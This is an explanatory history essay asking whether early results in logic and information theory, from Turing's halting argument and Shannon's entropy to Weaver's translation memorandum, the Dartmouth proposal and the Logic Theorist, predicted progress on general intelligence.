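# Did the early successes of formal logic and information theory predict progress on general intelligence?

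## The question, and what logic and information theory had achieved by 1950

Formal logic is the study of reasoning as the manipulation of symbols by exact rules. Information theory, which the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948, is the mathematical study of how much information a message source produces and how much a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. In the 1930s and 1940s, a handful of people used these tools on problems that had seemed to require human thought. They defined exactly what it means to follow a procedure, turned the design of switching circuits into algebra, described nerve cells as logical devices and defined a measure of information. By the mid-1950s, several of them expected that machines would soon be capable of much of the rest of intelligence.

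*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) looks back at the proposal that Shannon and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. According to the paper, it might have seemed plausible at the time that further progress in logic and information theory would solve all the remaining problems. Both fields had produced formal models, which describe a task in exact symbols and rules, or in exact probabilities, that a machine can work on. The paper notes that it was equally reasonable to suppose that these models had so far succeeded on "low-hanging fruit", the easiest problems, and that later gains would be much harder.

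The hopeful reading of these early successes depends on the continuum view, which holds that tasks requiring intelligence differ only in degree, so methods that work on the easy ones will extend to the hard ones. General intelligence, the ability to handle the whole range of problems people handle, is at the far end of this continuum.

The sceptical reading contains two claims that people often confuse. Diminishing returns means that the same methods keep working, but each further gain takes more effort or computing than the last. A discontinuity is a point beyond which the methods that produced the early gains produce none, so a different approach is needed. Both look like a slowdown to the people doing the work, but a bigger budget or a faster machine helps only with diminishing returns. The continuum view is compatible with diminishing returns, since a difference of degree can be enormous,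 but not with a discontinuity.

Armstrong and colleagues make a related distinction between "grind", where hard work and resources will reach the goal, and "insight", where someone has to have an unexpected idea first. They treat the difference as one of degree. They argue that managers can often predict grind quite well, while nobody knows how to predict when an open mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. So a forecaster who expects diminishing returns can still extrapolate to a later date, while one who expects a discontinuity has no curve to extrapolate from.

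A run of early successes fits both readings, because researchers who start with the easiest problems will succeed at first however hard the later ones are. The successes were also not independent of one another. Aspray (1985), in *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, a historian's survey, follows six central figures: Shannon, Alan Turing, Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts, Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. The most salient tie he finds among them is training in mathematical logic. Several successes with one set of tools, on problems that suited those tools, are weaker evidence than the same number achieved by unrelated methods, so the details of each result matter more than how many there were.

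### Proof without understanding

A short proof shows what it means to reason by manipulating symbols. Let F stand for "the fuse has blown", O for "the circuit is open" and S for "the bell is silent". The arrow → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The starting lines are:

1. F → O
2. O → S
3. ¬S

One rule is enough: from a line of the form X → Y together with the line ¬Y, write ¬X. Applied to lines 2 and 3, it gives:

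4. ¬O

Applied to lines 1 and 4, it gives:

5. ¬F

The fuse has not blown. A machine, or a clerk who had never heard of fuses, could write lines 4 and 5 by matching shapes.

Propositional logic, the part of logic that treats whole statements as units, also has a method that settles every question within it. One lists every combination of true and false for the letters that stand for statements and checks the formula in each case. Three letters give eight cases, and each further letter doubles the number, so thirty letters give more than a billion. The method always works in principle, but with enough letters it requires too much computation to be practical.

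Logic that includes statements about "all" or "some" objects has no such table, because there may be infinitely many objects. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a general procedure to decide whether any given formula of this richer logic has a proof. This is the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem.

### Turing's machine and its limit

To answer Hilbert, someone first had to define exactly what a procedure is. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. His first example uses four conditions to print 0 and 1 alternately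 forever. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first condition, moves right again in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right again in the fourth before returning to the first. The blank squares between the digits leave room for rough notes.

Turing claimed that such machines can do anything a person can compute by rule. To defend this, he broke down what a person does with pencil and squared paper into looking at a few symbols, changing one, shifting attention a short distance, and moving into another of finitely many states of mind. He also showed that his definition agreed with a quite different one by the American logician Alonzo Church, and that it covered large classes of familiar numbers, including π. He conceded that all arguments for the claim were bound to be "appeals to intuition".

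A machine's table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. Turing gave the full table for a universal machine that, given the description of any other machine on its tape, computes the same sequence as that machine. One machine can therefore perform every computation, provided that somebody writes the description.

The same paper also proves a limit on what machines can do. Some machines print digits for ever, and others print only finitely many. Suppose a tester could take the description of any machine and report which kind it was. Turing combined this imaginary tester with the universal machine to make a new machine, here called H. H goes through the whole numbers in order, treats each as the coded description of a machine, and tests it. It writes down the first digit of the output of the first machine that prints for ever, the second digit of the output of the second such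 machine, and so on. Each job ends after finitely many steps, so H itself prints for ever.

But H eventually reaches its own coded description. The tester cannot report that H stops printing, because H does not. If the tester reports that H prints for ever, H has to write down the next digit of its own output, which it can find only by computing that output up to and including that same digit. It would never finish. Both reports are impossible, so the tester cannot exist.

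Turing derived from this that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. He then constructed for each machine a formula that has a proof exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A general procedure for Hilbert's problem would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no such procedure exists. Turing explicitly distinguished this from the earlier result of Kurt Gödel, who had found statements with neither a proof nor a disproof inside a given formal system. Turing showed that there is no general method for determining which formulas have proofs.

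One consequence is a discontinuity, in the strict sense, within mathematics. Turing considered a sequence whose nth digit is 1 if n describes a machine that prints forever, and 0 if it does not. He allowed that people might calculate any given number of its digits, but not by a uniform process. After enough digits, he wrote, "an essentially new method is necessary" to get more.

This does not prove that machines cannot be intelligent, though the philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a conclusion of that kind from Gödel's theorem in 1961. Armstrong and colleagues reply that his argument assumes a working program behaves like a formal system that proves everything provable at once, which neither people nor programs do. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that settles every case, but it does not restrict how many cases a machine can settle or how useful those are. The universal machine can carry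 out any procedure that someone can write as a table, but Turing gave no table for understanding a sentence or recognising a face. His definition of the computable also takes no account of how long a computation lasts.

### Circuits and nerve cells

Turing's machine existed on paper, but Shannon (1938) showed in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* that ordinary electrical hardware obeys the laws of propositional logic. The paper came out of his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and dealt with relays, the electrically operated switches in telephone exchanges and industrial controls. He wrote 1 for an open circuit, which blocks the current, and 0 for a closed one. A plus sign stood for two switches in series, which block the current if either is open, so plus works like "or", with 1 as "true". A product stood for two switches in parallel, which block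 the current only if both are open, so it works like "and". This is the algebra of logic that George Boole founded in the nineteenth century.

An engineer can then simplify a circuit by calculation. One of the theorems is X + XY = X. The left side represents a switch X in series with a parallel pair, made up of Y and another switch that opens and closes together with X. When X is closed, the pair also lets current through, and when X is open, no current passes, so the engineer can remove the pair without changing when current flows. Shannon proved the theorems by checking every case, and this one has four. In a larger example, he reduced an expression with thirteen contacts to an equivalent one with six.

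Accounts differ on how much this changed at the time. Barnett, in *Applications of Boolean Algebra*, gives the usual one, in which the paper went on to revolutionise the study of switching. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, describes a slower change. Engineers could use the algebra in only a small number of situations, and had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful once they had created standard situations for it. If Bullynck is right, part of the success came from changing the problems to suit the formal model. Engineers have more freedom to do that with circuits than with spoken language or the contents of a room.

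In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Pitts, a mathematician, extended the same logic to the brain. They started from five simplifying assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions where other neurons act on it, are active at nearly the same time. The only significant delay is at the synapse. An active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing, and the structure of the network never changes.

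Take a neuron C that needs two active synapses, and let neurons A and B have one synapse each on it. C then works as an "and" gate, a device whose output is on only when both its inputs are on:

| A fires | B fires | Active synapses on C | C fires one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |

If A and B each have two synapses on C, either one alone is enough to fire C, and the gate becomes "or". If A has two synapses and B has an inhibitory one, C fires for "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons without loops can realise any condition built from statements about earlier firings with "and", "or" and "not", as long as the condition does not require firing when every input has been silent.

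They tried the method on a real illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but feels only cold if the contact lasts longer. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They assembled the wiring piece by piece from these two conditions.

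Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark. But its theorem establishes only that, given an exact description of a behaviour, a net for it exists. The description has to be found separately, and for the heat illusion it took two lines. Learning was also a problem, because real nets change with experience and the fifth assumption excludes change. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this by substituting fictitious nets of unchanging neurons with equivalent behaviour, but they added that neither of them considered the equivalence "a factual explanation" of learning.

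### Measuring information

Shannon (1948) began *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* by noting that messages often have meaning, but that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer needs to know that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages, since the system has to work for all of them. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, also at Bell Laboratories, had found in the 1920s that a logarithm is the natural measure of such a choice. Shannon's unit is the bit, the amount that a two-position switch can store.

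He extended the measure to choices that are not equally likely. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy of the source, its average information per symbol, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means that one adds up the terms for all outcomes. For a fair coin each outcome has probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The second coin is easier to predict, so each toss yields less news. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when one splits a choice into stages.

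Entropy sets the limit on how far one can compress a message. Suppose a source sends A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each. A fixed-length code uses two binary digits for every letter. Shannon's code, with 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, uses 1.75 on average. This average equals the source's entropy, so no code can use fewer digits per letter on average.

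Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information. In a noiseless teletype with 32 symbols, each symbol can carry five bits, so at n symbols a second the capacity is 5n bits a second. Now suppose a noisy line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and one digit in a hundred arrives wrong. The recipient does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting it leaves a rate of 919 bits a second, which is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly. If the noise is so heavy that the output is unrelated to the input, half the digits still arrive correctly by chance, but the same calculation gives a rate of zero.

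Shannon's main theorem proved that at any rate below capacity a suitable code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that above capacity no code does. This was surprising because making errors ever rarer seemed to require ever more repetition, which would push the rate towards zero. Shannon proved that such codes exist without constructing one. He showed that the average error over a whole class of codes could be made as small as he wished, so at least one code in the class had to be at least as good as the average. Engineers now knew exactly what rate to aim for but had no general method for reaching it.

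### Approximations to English

In the same paper, Shannon treated written English as a source that picks each symbol with certain probabilities, and he built imitations of it step by step. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space.

| What the process copies from English | Part of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
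| Frequencies of letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Frequencies of letter triples | WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID PONDENOME OF DEMONSTURES |
| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

To make the letter-pair sample, Shannon opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then turned to another page, read until that letter appeared, copied the letter after it, and repeated the search with the new letter. The method used no rules of grammar and no chosen subject, but each successive sample looked more like English, and each stayed coherent over about twice the distance that its statistics covered. He concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this type would represent a source satisfactorily.

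For a believer in the continuum view, it is hard to think of more encouraging evidence than a single method that improved steadily as one setting was increased. But the work grew quickly. A table of letter pairs has 729 entries, a table of triples 19,683 and a table of quadruples 531,441. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are a hundred million word pairs and a trillion triples. Shannon stopped at word pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". Returns were diminishing, and in 1948 nobody could tell whether a discontinuity lay ahead. The process had no representation of what any word refers to, so the samples could not show whether better statistics would ever produce a paragraph that made a point.

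Shannon also estimated the redundancy of English, which is the share of a text determined by the structure of the language rather than chosen freely by the writer. Several methods put it at roughly 50 per cent for ordinary English. In one, a person tries to restore letters that the experimenter has deleted from a passage. If the person can do this with half the letters deleted, the redundancy must exceed 50 per cent. The estimate left out any structure longer than about eight letters, and Shannon measured redundancy again in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951).

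## The hopes drawn from these results, 1947-1955

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, reasoned from these results to the much harder task of getting computers to translate. He had headed a wartime panel of several hundred mathematicians and knew how well statistical methods had worked against enemy codes, according to *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999), an article in the machine translation newsletter MT News International.

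### Weaver's question and Wiener's answer

In March 1947, Weaver wrote to Norbert Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to ask whether it was "unthinkable to design a computer which would translate", an idea he had been considering for a couple of years. He would have accepted inelegant but intelligible translations of scientific articles, where multiple meanings cause less trouble. He had guessed, without any official knowledge, that the new codebreaking methods worked even when the codebreaker did not know the language of the message. He suggested that a Russian article was "really written in English", but in strange symbols.

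Weaver and Wiener (1947) exchanged three letters on machine translation. In his reply at the end of April, Wiener feared that words in different languages lack sharp boundaries, and that they carry too many emotional and international associations for a nearly mechanical scheme to offer much hope. An example of the first problem is English "know", which covers two French verbs, *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places, so a translator cannot just swap one word for another.

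Wiener expected the new methods to work for recognising letters but doubted that they could handle what words mean. He conceded that Basic English, a simplified English with a small vocabulary, suggested that the mechanisation of speech could go further than it had. But Basic keeps its vocabulary small by giving words such as "get" far more uses than usual, which he thought was the reverse of mechanical. He called the mechanisation of language, beyond reading devices for the blind, "very premature". In the same letter he wrote that McCulloch's work on such devices fascinated him because the wiring diagram looked surprisingly like the visual cortex.

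Weaver replied in May with a calculation. He took a vocabulary of 2,000 words and treated every two-word combination, such as "get up" or "get back", as a single word. That gave 2,000 × 2,000, or four million, entries, which he thought "not so formidable a number to a modern computer".

As an estimate of storage, this was premature. In *Mechanical Translation*, a survey written for Weaver, his colleague Loomis (1951) reported that the Californian machine SWAC had an internal memory of 256 words, with a magnetic tape unit planned to raise this to 100,000. Even if each entry took up only one unit of memory, the tape would have held a fortieth of Weaver's list. Better engineering could close that gap, but Wiener's difficulty was not one of storage. A longer list has room for "get up", but somebody still has to decide what to put there, because people get up from chairs, get up petitions and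 get up speed. The calculation also did not address the mismatch between the words of different languages.

### Translation as deduction

In July 1949 Weaver sent some thirty acquaintances a memorandum, *Translation*, warning that his suggestions might be "patently silly to an expert". He first described how Andrew Booth and Richard Richens in Britain had worked out a way for a machine to look up words in a dictionary. If it failed to find "running", it would drop letters from the end until it found "run", and then look up the ending separately. Weaver observed that the machine would then print one translation of the word, although no single correct translation exists. He thought word-for-word output useless for literature but possibly valuable for technical material, since in mathematics a word has very nearly one meaning.

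He then proposed four more ambitious lines of attack, two of them drawn directly from the results of the previous decade. The argument from logic takes him only two short paragraphs:

1. McCulloch and Pitts had proved that a machine with a certain kind of loop in its wiring can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises.
2. Written language is, in part, an expression of logical character.
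3. To that extent, the problem of translation is "at least formally solvable".

The third line follows from the first two only if translating a sentence means deducing a conclusion from premises, and if someone has already written those premises in logical form. The premises would have to include the vocabulary and grammar of both languages, the logical structure of the sentence, and any facts about the world that help settle its meaning.

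The sentence "The boat is fast" can mean that the boat is quick or that it is tied up securely. From the first meaning and the premise that quick boats arrive early, a machine can validly deduce that this boat will arrive early. From the second meaning and the premise that secured boats do not drift, it can just as validly deduce that the boat will not drift. But a translator into French has to choose between *rapide* and *amarré*, and each deduction assumes that choice has already been made. The theorem applies once the sentence is in symbols, but much of a translator's skill lies in working out which symbols are right.

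Weaver limited his claim in two ways. He excluded the "alogical elements" of language, such as style and emotional content, and remained pessimistic about literary translation. He also wrote "formally solvable", which means solvable in principle and leaves open how long it would take to write the premises or run the deductions.

### Translation as codebreaking

Weaver based his other argument on the work of Shannon, with whom he was then publishing a book on information theory. He noted that Shannon's theory was general enough to include all of cryptography. He therefore found it "very tempting to say" that a book in Chinese is a book in English put into a "Chinese code". If useful methods existed for almost any cryptographic problem, he suggested, useful methods for translation might already exist too.

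The comparison with a code is the weak step in the argument. Someone who enciphers a message uses a key, a reversible rule for turning the original text into other symbols. A codebreaker can usually recognise the original because, unless the message is very short, the wrong keys produce gibberish. An author writing in Chinese is not applying a key to an English text. Several English translations may be equally good and others subtly wrong, and since all of them read like English, the statistics of English cannot by themselves identify the faithful ones. A translator also needs the meaning, which Shannon's theory leaves out.

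The wartime story that Weaver offered as evidence has the same gap. A mathematician who knew Turkish wrote a message of about a hundred words in Turkish, replaced its special letters with plain ones, and enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague tried to decipher it with a new method, without knowing Turkish or that the message was in Turkish. He came back the next day with a string of letters and said that the attempt had apparently failed. With the right spaces and a few corrections, the string was the original message. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters, which are to some degree alike in all languages.

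This was an impressive success, but the colleague had only used statistics to turn numbers into Turkish. He had not translated a word into English, and he could not even tell that he had succeeded. MT News International reports that researchers soon recognised that Weaver had confused decipherment with translation, which is easy to do because the same person often does both.

Weaver thought that probably only Shannon could judge how far the idea might go. When a colleague of Weaver's asked Shannon about machine translation in late 1950, Shannon answered that Bell Laboratories had so far only talked about it, according to Loomis's record.

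### Meaning from neighbouring words

Weaver drew a more modest lesson from the comparison with codes. He thought that translation was a statistical problem, which could be true even if a foreign text is not a cipher. He considered perfect translation "almost surely unattainable", but a process with a known percentage of error almost surely attainable. He wrote that one of the memorandum's chief purposes was to urge statistical studies of meaning as a necessary first step. Researchers returned to the codebreaking idea decades later, when they had far more text to count.

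Weaver proposed using the surrounding words to settle the meaning of an ambiguous one. Someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show N words on either side, and N is large enough, the meaning becomes clear. The practical question was how small N could be. Weaver expected the answer to vary, and thought N might be zero in an article on a known mathematical subject. For sociology he asked whether N = 5 would give a 95 per cent chance of choosing the right meaning 98 per cent of the time, and answered "Doubtless not". But researchers could measure such figures, and he suggested that N might differ from word to word, or that counting only the nearest nouns might work better.

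He also saw that a machine could not do this by storing every possible phrase. With the 2,000-word vocabulary he used, there are eight billion (2,000³) three-word sequences when N = 1, and about 2 × 10³⁶ eleven-word sequences when N = 5. He called this number "horrifying, even to a modern electronic computer", and hoped that someone would find a reasonable way around it.

Weaver argued that some value of N is always large enough, because the middle word of a well-written book is unambiguous to anyone who has read the whole book. This is true of a person who already knows the language and something of the subject, but a machine without that knowledge might not be able to use the same clues. He also guessed that relatively few nouns, verbs and adjectives are ambiguous, which MT News International calls badly wrong.

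The approach Weaver thought most promising relied on neither theorem. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from separate towers that share a basement. A translator might go down from Chinese to a common, still undiscovered "universal language" and come up into Arabic. This would require a "presumably tremendous amount of work" on the logical structure of languages before anyone could mechanise translation. Weaver therefore saw that somebody would have to write the premises, although he did not mention this when he argued from McCulloch and Pitts.

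The response to the memorandum was mixed, but MT News International calls it probably the most influential publication in the early days of machine translation and the direct stimulus for research in the United States. In 1951 MIT appointed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to a research post in machine translation. Very little experimental work supported the hopes at that point. Loomis found small groups in California and England who agreed that the first job was to build an electronic dictionary that would print several possible equivalents under each word. The work on SWAC had stopped when the money ran out.

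### Turing's forecast and his reasons for it

Weaver set no date for any of this, but Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set one for a test that covers almost any subject. In the first version of this test, the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a computer took the man's part.

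Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Pure guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so this standard is well below that of a machine nobody can tell from a person. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

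Turing's earlier result on the universal machine let him consider one computer, rather than every kind, and ask how much storage, how much speed and what program it would need to play the game. But the result does not show that a suitable program exists, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

What he had were estimates. For storage he compared these figures:

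| Store | Capacity in binary digits |
|---|---|
| The computer at Manchester in 1950 | about 165,000 |
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10⁷ |
| Enough for the imitation game, in Turing's opinion | 10⁹ |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ |
| The human brain, on various estimates | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ |

Turing favored the lower estimates of the brain's storage capacity. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it and that most of the rest held visual memories. His figure of 10⁹ binary digits depends on that fraction, for which he gave no evidence. Speed worried him less, since parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

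He regarded the program as the main remaining problem. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the whole store. He was treating the program as what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, a large but predictable amount of labour, and assuming that the sixty people would know what to write.

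Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. The experimenter would try one child-machine after another and keep the ones that learned best. Turing had already taught one machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful. He did not know whether to start by teaching a machine chess or by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English, and recommended trying both.

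Turing also questioned arguments from past machines. People have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and fit for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this a poor inference, because human works and customs are not "very suitable material to which to apply scientific induction". He was answering sceptics who generalised from the failures of early machines, but the same caution applies to generalising from their successes. He did not present his own forecast as an extrapolation from those successes.

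### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Shannon wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). It asked Weaver's foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. The foundation funded the gathering, which lasted five weeks according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

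The study was to start from what its four proposers called a conjecture. They proposed that every aspect of learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". This assumes that a computer can carry out any process that is described exactly enough, which Turing's universal machine gave good reason to believe. It also assumes that every feature of intelligence has an exact description, or in other words a formal model. The results of the 1930s and 1940s had supplied such models for some tasks, but they could not establish that every task has one.

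They listed seven problems, and were frank about how far each had got:

| Problem | Its state in 1955, according to the proposal |
|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Speed and memory may be too small, but the main obstacle is that people cannot write programs that make full use of them |
| Programming a computer to use a language | Thought may largely consist of manipulating words by rules, but nobody has formulated this precisely or worked out examples |
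| Neuron nets that form concepts | Partial results; more theory needed |
| Theory of the size of a calculation | Partial results by Shannon and McCarthy |
| Self-improvement | Some schemes exist and deserve further study |
| Abstractions | Several types have distinct definitions, others less so |
| Randomness and creativity | An attractive but "clearly incomplete" conjecture that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some guided randomness |

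The fourth problem is to develop a theory of how much calculation a task requires, a question Turing's definition of the computable had left out. If a machine can check a proposed answer to a problem, it can in principle try all possible answers in order, but the proposal dismissed this method as inefficient.

The proposers made a separate, much smaller claim about the near future. They thought "a significant advance" was possible in "one or more" of these problems if a carefully selected group worked together for a summer. They did not define a significant advance or promise to solve any of the problems. Their conjecture about every feature of intelligence has no date, so combining the two claims misreads the proposal as a promise of general intelligence by September 1956. The proposal was still bold, since its problems included language and machines that improve themselves. By calling programming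 the main obstacle, the proposers also implied that existing computers could already do much more than anyone had got them to do. On that view, progress depended mainly on new ideas, and larger machines would not be enough.

McCarthy and colleagues did not write in their proposal that success in logic and information theory made success elsewhere likely. The earlier results appear mostly in the proposers' biographies, as a reason to trust the proposers. The continuum view appears in Shannon's statement of what he hoped to work on. He noted that discussions of machine intelligence usually turn to the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He wanted to start with a simple, indifferent environment and a simple model of a brain adapted to it, then make both more complex "through a series of easy stages" until they approached those activities.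 This is a sensible way to organise research, but the phrase implies that each stage will be about as easy as the last, which his work up to then could not show.

Shannon's other topic was applying information theory to computers and brains. He compared sending messages reliably over a noisy channel to computing reliably with faulty parts, and hoped to find something like channel capacity for computers. He was more cautious about this topic. Communication theory usually dealt with information flowing one way, but in a network it flows round closed loops, and for that case he wrote that "a whole new approach seems necessary".

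McCarthy planned to study the relation between language and intelligence by developing a new kind of logical language. Existing ones either gave computers instructions for calculations specified in advance or formalised parts of mathematics, and nobody had tried to make proofs in them as short as informal ones. In English, people can make conjectures, talk about their own progress on a problem, and set up new languages when they need them. McCarthy wanted an artificial language with similar powers that included the notions of physical object and event, and in which short English arguments would stay short. He hoped to use it to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks.

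Minsky was working on machines that learn by trial and error. He warned that a machine that cannot form abstractions from what it senses will get through a complicated environment only in "painfully slow steps". He wanted a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out actions there first, and he hoped to have a design almost ready to program by the summer. Rochester, who wanted machines to show originality, had already simulated nets of neurons on a computer. He reported that this approach could not work yet because too many links between neural activity and problem solving were unknown. He thought it reasonable either to copy how the brain produces originality or to write programs for a class of problems that require it. He wrote that either approach would probably succeed eventually, but that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take".

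## Programs that proved theorems and played games, 1956-1961

In June 1956, the summer of the Dartmouth workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon specified a program called the Logic Theorist in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). It searches for proofs in propositional logic, a task people had regarded as creative. Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Their colleague Cliff Shaw later got the program running on RAND's computer.

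In *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, O'Leary (1991) calls the Logic Theorist the first published example of automated theorem proving. The logician Martin Davis wrote a program in 1954 to prove theorems about addition, but he did not publish the results.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon took their test problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived a large part of mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that contained the goal as a special case. If there was none, it looked for a known theorem of the form "X → goal" and made X the new goal. It could also split a goal X → Z into X → Y and Y → Z if it already had one of the two.

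Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, illustrates the method. It means that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.

1. The goal is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, and no earlier theorem contains it as a special case.
2. An earlier theorem, 2.16, is (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). If A is p and B is p ∨ q, its right-hand part is the goal, so it is enough to prove p → (p ∨ q).
3. Another earlier theorem, 2.2, is A → (A ∨ B). Putting p for A and q for B gives p → (p ∨ q), and the search is over.

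These lines form a proof when read from the bottom up. The second step is difficult because many earlier theorems might help, and each one produces a new goal that could itself be pursued in several ways. The program chose among these options using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*. For theorem 2.85, it found a new and better proof than its designers expected, according to *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Most of the 14 failures came from a lack of time or storage, but its designers knew it could never prove one of the theorems. It spent 12 minutes on theorem 2.45 and gave up after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which lets one regroup "p or (q or r)" as "(p or q) or r".

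Much of the excitement came from choosing a task that required reasoning. *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, describes a belief going back at least to Aristotle that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If a machine could reason, the rest of intelligence might seem easier. The designers also wanted to learn how people solve difficult problems, as they explained in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), so they preferred methods that resembled human ones.

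They also argued that heuristics were necessary. A truth table can show that a formula is always true, but it does not produce a proof like those in *Principia*. They estimated that an automatic procedure that does produce such proofs would need thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45.

### Wang's program

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds on an IBM 704 computer. His program, described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960), used no heuristics. He adapted methods that the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had developed in the 1930s, which break a formula into simpler parts until no search is needed.

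Each line of a proof has a left side and a right side. The line is correct if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. A statement with "not" in front of it can cross to the other side if it loses the "not". An "or" on the right separates into its two parts. Theorem 2.45 then takes three steps:

| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(P ∨ Q) | ¬P |
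| Move the left-hand formula across | nothing | ¬P, P ∨ Q |
| Move ¬P across | P | P ∨ Q |
| Separate the "or" | P | P, Q |

P is now on both sides of the last line, so that line must be correct, and so must the theorem. Other signs have similar rules, some of which split one line into two. Every step removes a sign, so the process always ends. If the two sides of any final line share no letter, the formula is not a theorem, and that line gives a counterexample.

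| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, out of the same 52 theorems | 38 | 52 |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |

Wang's program proved all 52 in less than five minutes, including the time for reading cards and printing. The two programs ran on different computers, so the times do not measure the methods alone. But unlike the Logic Theorist's method, Wang's is certain to reach an answer if it has enough time and storage. The program went on to prove about 220 theorems, the whole of the first five chapters of *Principia*, in 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent on calculation.

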